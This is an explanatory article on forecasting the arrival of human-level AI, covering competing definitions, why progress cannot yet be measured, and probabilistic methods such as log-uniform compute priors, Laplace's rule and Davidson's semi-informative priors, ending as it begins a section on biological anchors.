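# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive before it can be measured

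## What is being forecast, and why it cannot yet be measured

Human-level AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of work people do. In 1973 the British computer scientist Donald Michie published the earliest expert survey on when it would arrive, according to Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Today AI researchers answer surveys on the question, volunteers forecast it on public platforms, and modelling groups derive dates from trends in computing.

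Nobody knows how much computing power or research human-level AI will take, and no test measures how far away it is. Forecasters who give different dates are also often predicting different things, because they define "human-level" differently.

### The definitions in use

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered, defines two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The HLMI question excluded tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

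HLMI and FAOL should arrive at nearly the same time, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could also take over every occupation. Yet respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but the survey's wording covers machines that someone could build, whether or not anyone does. People probably just answer differently when they picture jobs instead of tasks.

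HLMI is also an ambiguous label. An older definition, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires only a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human, and doesn't mention cost. Muehlhauser made that definition more specific. His version requires the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Each figure can be adjusted to suit the question. For effects on the job market, he suggested 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and the same cost as a human worker. For the danger of losing control of AI, he suggested a few chosen occupations, such as AI research and computer security, at the level of the 90th-percentile worker and at any cost.

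Forecasting platforms need targets on which a referee can rule. The early text of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists four feats for a single unified system:

- passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person in conversation, at the standard of a chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize (silver level);
- scoring 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve;
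- reaching the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person can do all of this easily, according to the question's author. Metaculus has since renamed the target, and the question now reads *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

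A harder Metaculus question concerns the "first general AI system". Manifold's copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad question-and-answer exam, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, finds these criteria both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags, so a system that could already do remote office work may fail because it can't assemble the car. But the criteria don't test long projects or new scientific ideas, and a system could meet them while being unable to do most remote jobs.

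*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a definition that excludes physical work, written for a standing panel of forecasters. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Even a very capable system would not count if its developer kept it in-house.

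The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely gives up the term AGI because people define it so differently. Its main milestone is narrower, an "automated coder" that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. In the thought experiment that defines this milestone, a present-day company removes all its human coders and lets the AI use 5% of its computing power, and the work goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Under either definition, the engineers may still be worth keeping, because the company may well prefer having both to having AI alone. The milestone also excludes judgement about which experiments to run, which the project models separately as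 "research taste".

Transformative AI is a different kind of concept because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues report that modellers often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A machine confined to a laboratory could hardly meet Karnofsky's definition, but it is conceivable that a collection of narrow systems would, even if none of them were at human level.

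| Target | Used by | Physical work | Cost limit | What counts as arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | AI Impacts | included | cheaper than human workers | feasibility |
| FAOL | AI Impacts | included | cheaper than human workers | feasibility |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky | unspecified | none | effect on the economy or society |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | none | none | a demonstration, or a credible claim by the developer |
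| First general AI system | Metaculus, copied by Manifold | one task, the model car | none | a demonstration, a credible claim by the developer, or a committee vote |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | excluded | five times human labour | commercial release |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | excluded | 5% of the company's computing power | capability inside one company |

Much of the apparent disagreement in the last column comes from forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts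 the capability and an economist who forecasts the effects can give very different dates and both be right.

### Three obstacles to measurement

The dispute over definitions is one obstacle, since a measurement needs an agreed quantity. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to define one by dividing general intelligence into ten domains, based on a standard psychological theory of human cognition, and adapting psychologists' tests to each. Sarma and colleagues report the scores as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with critical deficits in areas such as long-term memory. A forecaster who thinks memory is indispensable would weight it more heavily and get a different number. The remaining points could also be far harder to gain than the earlier ones, so a score of 57% does not mean that the work is a little over half done. Still, a forecaster can get around the dispute by picking a definition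 and sticking to it.

Even if everyone accepted the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, existing tests could not fully establish whether a system meets it. A full test would cover nearly everything professionals do in every non-physical occupation, including projects that run for months and depend on colleagues and clients. Available tests mostly consist of self-contained tasks with checkable answers, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory evaluation can settle whether a system has the broad abilities that matter most. The Turing test, which both Metaculus questions include, is no substitute, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls it defunct.

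Question-writers therefore rely on votes. Metaculus has the question's author and two AI experts decide contested cases. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. No one is assigned to judge when the automated coder has arrived. One reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know, since there may be no clear moment when companies would rather lose their engineers than the AI.

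Enough funding might produce the missing tests, but there is no past case of human-level AI to calibrate them against. A thermometer can be calibrated in melting ice and boiling water. A forecaster who sees the best systems score 80% on some test can't check whether human-level AI arrives at 85%, at 100%, or long after the test has become trivial. Forecasters also have no record of dating this event correctly, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

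A test score is informative about a person's other abilities only because those abilities usually occur together in people. A student at the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics can almost certainly also follow a conversation, learn a video game and put together a model car, so nobody bothers to check. A machine can get the same score without having those other abilities, so giving people the same test does not calibrate it for machines, even though people are at human level by definition.

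### "Human level" when abilities are uneven

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand, so the skills that feel effortless rely on the most biological machinery. If he is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate.

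The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes that the paradox predicts anything and thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Even if he is right, the weaker claim still holds that a machine can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. Current systems are also uneven, though their strengths differ from those of systems in 1988. GPT-5 scored low on long-term memory but much higher in some other areas, and AI still does worse at robotics than at work on a screen.

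A hypothetical example shows how this affects the idea of a human level. In it, a system's score on each of five tasks is a multiple of a competent person's performance, and every score doubles each year.

| Task | Now | In one year | In three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| D | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |

On average, the system already performs at almost three times the human level. It reached human level on most tasks a year ago, with task C, and will reach it on every task three years from now. Two forecasters who accept every number in the table could therefore give dates four years apart, depending on whether they mean most tasks or all of them. When the system reaches human level on task E, it will be 64 times as good as a person at task A. Real abilities won't advance in step like this, but Muehlhauser similarly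 concluded that a machine that reaches human level at the last occupation on the list will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others. HLMI in the survey sense is therefore a much higher bar than "human-level" suggests.

### Probabilities over dates

Without a measurement, a careful forecast is a probability distribution over dates. It assigns a probability to each year and the remainder to "never". The cumulative distribution gives the chance of arrival by a given date, and the median is the date when that chance reaches 50%. AI Impacts built its distribution from three points per respondent. Half the people who got the HLMI question named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%; the other half gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

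A forecaster can also express the same beliefs as the chance of arrival each year, given no arrival so far. If that chance is a constant 5%, the chance that the milestone arrives within *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten years and passes 50% during the fourteenth. The most likely single year is the first, at 5%, since the chance for the second is only 95% of 5%, or 4.75%. The most likely year and the median are therefore thirteen years apart in the same forecast. Seen from the start, the chance of arrival in year eleven is about 3%, but someone who has waited ten years without an arrival should put it at 5%, provided the constant rate was right. Forecasters still have to decide whether the rate should fall as failures accumulate or rise as investment grows.

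Some published medians are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters for the probability that its panel will agree AGI exists before the end of the century, and then for the year this will happen if it does. If a forecaster answers 60% to the first question, the overall probability by their median year is only 30%.

Forecasters also need a unit for difficulty. Many models measure it by the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer, needed to train a system, that is, to fit it to its data. Because the totals are so large, forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴. Someone who places the requirement between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP is unsure by a factor of a million. If the compute available for training grew tenfold every two years, that range would amount to twelve years of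 uncertainty about the date.

Any such distribution depends on how hard human-level AI is to build, what must exist before anyone can build it, and how far along the work is now. Arguments about timing often fail to separate these three questions. Muehlhauser describes a common argument that lists what current systems lack, such as hierarchical planning and long-term memory, judges that researchers are nowhere close to solving these problems, and concludes that HLMI is at least so many years away. The list is a claim about prerequisites, "nowhere close" is a claim about progress, and the number of years depends on difficulty. He had seen nobody support such a bound with much more than gut feeling. Any one of the three claims can be wrong on its own. Long-term memory, for example, might turn out to be unnecessary, or necessary but nearly solved, or necessary and unsolved but easy.

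## Treating difficulty as an unknown quantity

### Single figures

The simplest way to handle difficulty is to guess one number for it and divide by the rate of work. Alan Turing did this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) for a computer that could do well at his imitation game, now called the Turing test. He wrote that he would be surprised if the job took more than 10⁹ binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so 10⁹ digits meant a million days of work. Sixty people working every day for fifty years would put in about 1.1 million days (60 × 50 × 365), so they could finish around the year 2000 if they threw nothing away.

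An ordinary desktop computer had about 10⁹ bits of memory by 2000, so Turing was right about the hardware, but he was wrong about the labour. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, cites a count of 22,400 AI researchers who published in 2019 and assumes there were ten in 1956. If their number grew at a steady rate, the field had put in about 18,000 researcher-years by 2000. That is six times Turing's 3,000, and still no machine could play the game well.

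The failed assumption was that programmers already knew what to write and only needed time to write it. They didn't know, and most of the effort went into finding out. Automatic training produces most of the content of today's conversational programs, so nobody wrote them digit by digit either. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, contains 175 billion numbers produced by training. At 16 bits each, they come to 2.8 × 10¹² binary digits, or 2,800 times Turing's figure. Turing half expected something like this. He remarked that a faster method seemed desirable, and proposed a machine that would learn as a child does.

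Experts can't reliably rank unsolved problems by difficulty either. In a post from about 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recounts a lecture that the mathematician David Hilbert gave in the early 1920s. Hilbert thought that everyone in the room would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. The transcendence proof came a few years later, Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

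Opinions vary even more widely for AI. MIRI also quotes a 2009 conversation in which its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found it fairly obvious that an AI able to improve itself would arrive within 10 to 100 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable. The post concludes that nobody should be as much as 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. That rules out confidence in most single dates, but forecasters still have to decide how to distribute the probability.

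### Spreading the guess over orders of magnitude

Suppose a forecaster knows only that training a human-level system will take less than 10⁴¹ FLOP. If they treat every number of FLOP below that limit as equally likely, they will be 90% sure that the requirement is within a factor of ten of the limit, because nine tenths of those numbers lie above 10⁴⁰. They will also put the chance that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough at one in a hundred billion. Someone who knows almost nothing about the difficulty shouldn't be that confident, even though treating every number as equally likely may seem modest.

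A log-uniform distribution avoids this by giving every factor of ten the same probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the difficulty lies between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, which are rough estimates of the computation in one human upbringing and in the whole of animal evolution. This range spans 17 orders of magnitude, so each starts with a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. If developers then train systems with up to 10²⁷ FLOP and don't get human-level AI, that rules out three orders of magnitude, and the probability of each of the remaining 14 rises to 1/14, or about 7%.

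To turn this into dates, the forecaster needs to know how fast developers move up the scale. Developers can move up by using more computation or by using it more efficiently, and the gains from efficiency can be large. MIRI cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, and about a minute with those of 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to that speedup, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. In AI, Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis showing that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell 44-fold in seven years.

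Forecasters combine the two effects into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a fixed reference year. If a developer uses ten times as many FLOP as before, and better algorithms now need only a third as many FLOP to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

Half of the remaining probability lies in the next seven orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will cover that range in seven years. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, it will cover log₁₀ 3.6 = 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, so the same range will take 7 ÷ 0.556 = 12.6 years.

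The result depends heavily on the upper end of the range:

| Upper end of the range | Chance per factor of ten | Half used up at 10x a year | Half used up at 3.6x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 14% | 3.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 7% | 7 years | 12.6 years |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP, with a 20% chance that more is needed | 5.5% | 9.1 years | 16.4 years |
| 10⁴⁸ FLOP | 5% | 10.5 years | 18.9 years |

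The lower end of the range doesn't affect the forecast in the first, second and fourth rows. A forecaster who had started the range at 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10²⁴ would have lost more probability to the failures so far, but would have the same 14 orders of magnitude left and so the same forecast. The forecast therefore depends on the upper limit, which is the one furthest from anything people have built.

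It also depends on growth continuing. Developers can't get through seven more orders of magnitude just by spending more, since a training run that cost $100 million would then cost $10¹⁵, around nine times the world's annual output. Most of the increase would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If those slow down, the probability per factor of ten stays the same, but the dates become later.

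Davidson used a distribution of this kind as one of his models. He assigned a 4% probability to each factor of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and 20% to a requirement above that range. GPT-3, the largest system at the time, had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. He expected the price of computation to fall by a factor of 100 between 2020 and 2036. If spending on the largest training run reached $100 million by 2036, he put the chance of success by then at 15%, and if it reached $100 billion, at 29%.

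In the cheaper scenario, training compute would grow by about 3.3 orders of magnitude over those sixteen years. If the largest runs have already reached 10²⁷ FLOP, as the illustrative example assumes, that growth has happened ten years early. The model assigned only a 15% chance of success over that range of compute, so the lack of success is only weak evidence against it.

### What failure alone can tell

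A forecaster who distrusts every limit on the compute scale can start instead from the fact that people have tried and failed to build human-level AI for decades. AI became a research field in 1956, at a conference at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there had been 70 years of failure. Dividing successes by attempts can't give the right forecast, because counting each year as an attempt gives 0/70, or no chance of success in any future year. The same calculation would have ruled out every invention until the day it was made.

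The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar problem. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, his method assumes that each year of research has the same chance *p* of success, and that nobody knows what *p* is. At the start, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For any given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value of *p* gets a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of success in the next year is the average of *p* under these weights:

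∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before counting. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

The chance of ten straight years without success is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 71/81, so the chance of at least one success is 10/81, or about 12%. The median wait is 71 years, because the chance of no success in that time is 71/142, or one half.

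The rule is far too optimistic about 1956. With no failures on record, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. As Davidson points out, ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and anyone at Dartmouth could have known that. A forecast that starts from the rule will still be somewhat too optimistic after allowing for the failures since.

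The same flaw affects the common rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Someone who knows only that a building went up a month ago would conclude that it will probably stand for about another month, but most buildings last much longer.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but changes the starting point. He chooses a first-trial probability *f*, the chance of success in the first year of trying, and uses a starting distribution that favours small values of *p* accordingly. In the simplest version, the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*) raised to the power 1/*f* − 2. If *f* is 1/2, the power is zero, all values are equally likely, and the result is Laplace's rule. After *n* failures the power becomes 1/*f* − 2 + *n*, and the same integral as before gives

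chance of success in the next trial = 1/(1/*f* + *n*)

He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge about research projects but none about how AI works. Starting with *f* = 1/300 is the same as using Laplace's rule after 298 imaginary failures. After 70 real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370. The chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of real failures. For ten years, this is 10/379, or 2.6%.

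| First-trial probability | Years from 1956 to a 50% chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the next year after 70 failures | Chance between 2026 and 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower an optimist's estimate but hardly change a pessimist's. Someone who began at 1/2 has had to come down to 1/72, while someone who began at 1/1000 has moved only to 1/1070. The table gives little support to the common argument that success must still be far off because researchers have tried for so long without it. Failure rules out a high chance of success in the next decade, but an estimate as low as 1% requires having thought in 1956 that the task would probably take centuries.

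The formula also includes a setting for how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, *v*, and the chance of success on the next trial becomes 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*). The calculations above use *v* = 1. If *f* is 1/100, 50 failures lower the chance to 1/150 when *v* is 1, to 1/600 when *v* is 0.1, and only to 1/105 when *v* is 10. Davidson found the last two changes unreasonable and settled on values between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range matters little. With *f* at 1/300, his chance of success by 2036 was 4.2% for *v* = 1 and 3.6% for *v* = 0.5.

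That leaves *f*, which Davidson considers the most important input and the hardest to pin down. He estimates it from four reference classes, or groups of past and present cases that resemble the development of AI in some way:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 major successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and gets a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
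- Ambitious technologies that scientific fields were working on in 2020. He counts ten that could transform society and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, which suggests a value below 1/100.
- Developments that transformed work and society. If history contains two, the value should be below 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures. Data from AI Impacts suggest that mathematicians solve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 a year.

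He describes all four arguments as fairly weak. His preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, mistakenly gives his best guess as 4%, which is the chance of human-level AI by 2036 that follows from 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a chance of about 15% by that year.

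### What to count as a trial

So far a trial has been a year. In a report published in March 2021, Davidson estimated the chance that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. His central estimate was 4% when he counted trials in years. But success is surely more likely in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when ten do, so he also tried counting trials in terms of researchers' work and computing power.

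In the version based on labour, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that the field has ever put in. He takes percentages from a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^φ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* describes how much existing knowledge helps or hinders further progress. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate, which suggests that *φ* is less than 1. If so, *A* is proportional to *R* raised to the power 1/(1 − *φ*), where *R* is the total researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in *R* then raises *A* by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if *φ* is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that each 1% of technical progress is equally likely to be the one that yields AGI.

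He also considered treating each researcher-year as a trial, but rejected the idea. In an exponentially growing field, that rule makes the chance of success in the next year start low, climb, and then stay high indefinitely, even after a thousand years of failure.

Davidson assumed that the value of 1/300 applies to a field whose total research effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research grows by 11% a year. At that rate, a calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of success by 2036 is then 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, double the result for calendar years. The same calculation from 2026 gives 5% for the next ten years instead of 2.6%.

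In the version based on computing, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute behind the largest training run so far. One way to set the odds is to estimate how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of total research effort. The ImageNet analysis suggests about five, since compute needs fell 44-fold, or 5.5 halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. With five doublings and an *f* of 1/300, each tenfold increase in compute counts as about 11 years of ordinary research. Davidson starts the count in 1956 at one dollar's worth of computation, and compute grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between then and GPT-3. The resulting chance of success by 2036 is 7% if spending on the largest run reaches $100 million and 13% if it reaches $100 billion.

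For his central compute estimate, he averaged these results with those of three other models, including the log-uniform one, and got 15%. In two of the four, the count starts much later than 1956 and so includes fewer failures, which raises the average.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
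| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's overall forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He then updated the weights to account for the failed trials up to 2020, which reduced the weight of any rule under which AGI would probably have been built by then.

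### Objections to the method

A trial is an artificial unit, whether it is a year of research or a 1% increase in compute, and the choice of unit can affect the answer. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the first ten years of AI research is 91% if a trial is a year, 83% if it is two years and 99% if it is a month. Davidson replies that a forecaster should first decide on something like the chance of success in the first 20 years and then choose *f* to match. Shorter trials will then have a lower *f*, which offsets the larger number of them. Even under Laplace's rule, the length of a trial hardly matters by now, because counting the 70 years of failure as 840 months gives almost the same chance of success in the next ten years.

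This reply only works for different ways of dividing up the same quantity. Years, researcher-years and compute have grown at different rates, so switching between them changes the forecast, nearly quadrupling it in the table above. Davidson could not settle which one was right and set the weights by intuition.

A related complaint is that research is cumulative, so the chance of success can't have been the same in 1957 as in 1990. Davidson tested this by dividing AGI into independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%, which follows from an *f* of 1/300. The chance by 2036 was 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises because having more parts makes early success less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. A version in which researchers must finish the parts in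 order gave similar results after the first few decades.

But this test assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many parts are still missing. If three independent parts were known to be missing in 2020, and each had a 20% chance of completion by 2036 under Laplace's rule, the chance of completing all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson stresses that independence is a strong assumption. In a version of the model with a thousand independent parts, completing 997 would not raise the estimated chance of completing the last three. In practice, whatever solved the 997 would probably help with the rest.

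The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. A list of technologies that scientific fields built leaves out those they tried and failed to build, although Davidson says he allowed for this in his cautious estimate. Reviewers of the report suggested other comparisons, such as hard business problems, or ancient ambitions like immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Someone who thinks AGI is more like teleportation will choose a much lower *f* than someone who thinks it is more like flying to the moon. Davidson accepts that reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

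The record of failure helps somewhat in choosing between values of *f*, but only at the high end. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weights would have shifted to 7%, 36% and 56%, making 1/10 unlikely. If the candidates had been 1/1000 and 1/10,000, the weights would have moved only from 50% each to 49% and 51%. Both values made 64 years of failure almost certain, so it would take centuries more of failure to distinguish between them.

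It is also unclear how *f* should change with the definition of the target. The reference classes are broad enough to fit many milestones, and Davidson concedes that small changes in the definition might make no difference to his judgement. But a program that matches people at cognitive tasks could arrive long before machines that meet the definition of HLMI, which also covers physical tasks. A method that gives both the same date does not account for this difference.

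The method's most serious gap is that it ignores partial progress. Its count of failures depends only on whether AGI exists, so a year in which AI improved enormously and a year in which it stood still both count as one failure. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure. Even if that measure is imperfect, it would be odd to treat the time between the two systems as evidence that AGI is harder than people thought. The labour version does count the rapid growth in the number of researchers, but that growth is probably partly a response to progress, and Davidson notes that his models leave out this effect.

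Davidson deliberately left out partial progress. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only about the field's inputs and its failure to produce AGI. He meant the answer as a starting point, which a forecaster should then adjust up or down for everything else they know. In 2021 he thought existing systems were too weak for AGI to arrive within a few years, and calculated that his forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025. Much of that drop comes from losing five of the sixteen years.

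There was no AGI by 2025, so the method now gives 4.6%. Taking that as a current forecast would be a mistake, because the adjustment was based on the weakness of AI systems in 2020, and they have since become far more capable. A forecaster who lowered the estimate in 2021 because of evidence about capabilities should also let that kind of evidence raise it now.

### Why the two approaches disagree

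The log-uniform example and Davidson's compute rule can give very different probabilities from the same facts. If the largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and grows 3.6-fold a year for ten years, compute grows by 5.6 orders of magnitude, ignoring better algorithms. The log-uniform example, with its upper end at 10⁴¹ FLOP, spreads the probability evenly over the remaining 14 orders of magnitude, so the chance of reaching human-level AI in those ten years is 5.6/14, or 40%. Under Davidson's rule, with *f* at 1/300 and five doublings of compute counted as one doubling of research, the chance is only about 10%.

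Failure also changes the two forecasts in opposite ways. Under Davidson's rule, each failure lowers the probability that the next trial will succeed. In the log-uniform example, the next tenfold increase in compute has a 1/14 chance of being enough. If it fails, the following one has a 1/13 chance, then 1/12, and so on. After a failure at 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the forecaster would be certain that the next tenfold increase would be enough, which makes sense only for someone who is sure that 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough. Reserving a 20% probability for requirements above 10⁴¹ FLOP removes the certainty, but each failure still raises the chance of success at each remaining step.

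Davidson recommends the log-uniform distribution to anyone who has good reason to believe in an upper limit, because his own formula handles limits badly. He gives the example of a forecaster who knows that success needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. To fit both beliefs, his formula has to put more than half of the probability below 10²³ FLOP. The formula has a long tail, and the only way to keep the probability above 10⁴⁰ FLOP down to 10% is to concentrate the rest near 10²⁰.

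Neither approach stays within the limits on confidence that MIRI proposed. With an upper end at 10⁴¹ FLOP and growth of 3.6-fold a year, the log-uniform example puts all its probability in the next 25 years or so, which implies a 100% chance of success within 30. Counting in years with *f* at 1/300 gives a 79% chance that the wait from 2026 will exceed a century. Laplace's rule meets both limits, at 30% for the next 30 years and 42% for more than a century, but only because it starts from an assumption that nobody would have accepted in 1956. MIRI's limits are also a judgement, and a forecaster could reject them. But being more confident of an early arrival than they allow requires a reason to think that some particular amount of computation would be enough.

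## The brain and evolution as guides to difficulty

The human brain is one reason to think that a particular amount of computation would be enough for human-level AI. A process that people broadly understand produced human intelligence with a limited amount of computation. If engineers can match that process with a comparable amount, an estimate of what nature used is also an estimate of how hard human-level AI is to build. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020 (TAI stands for transformative AI).

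### The four premises

The existence of human intelligence shows that a physical system can have it. Anyone who measures difficulty in FLOP must also assume that ordinary computers can do what neurons do.

Human intelligence is the product of evolution, which shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and of the few decades each brain spends learning. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years (10⁹ seconds). Her estimate for all animal brains since the first neurons is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The amount of computation needed to develop human-level AI depends on how much of evolution's work engineers have to repeat. They can skip some of it by designing a network and training it on what people have written, but nobody knows how to write down the learning abilities that the genome gives a newborn.

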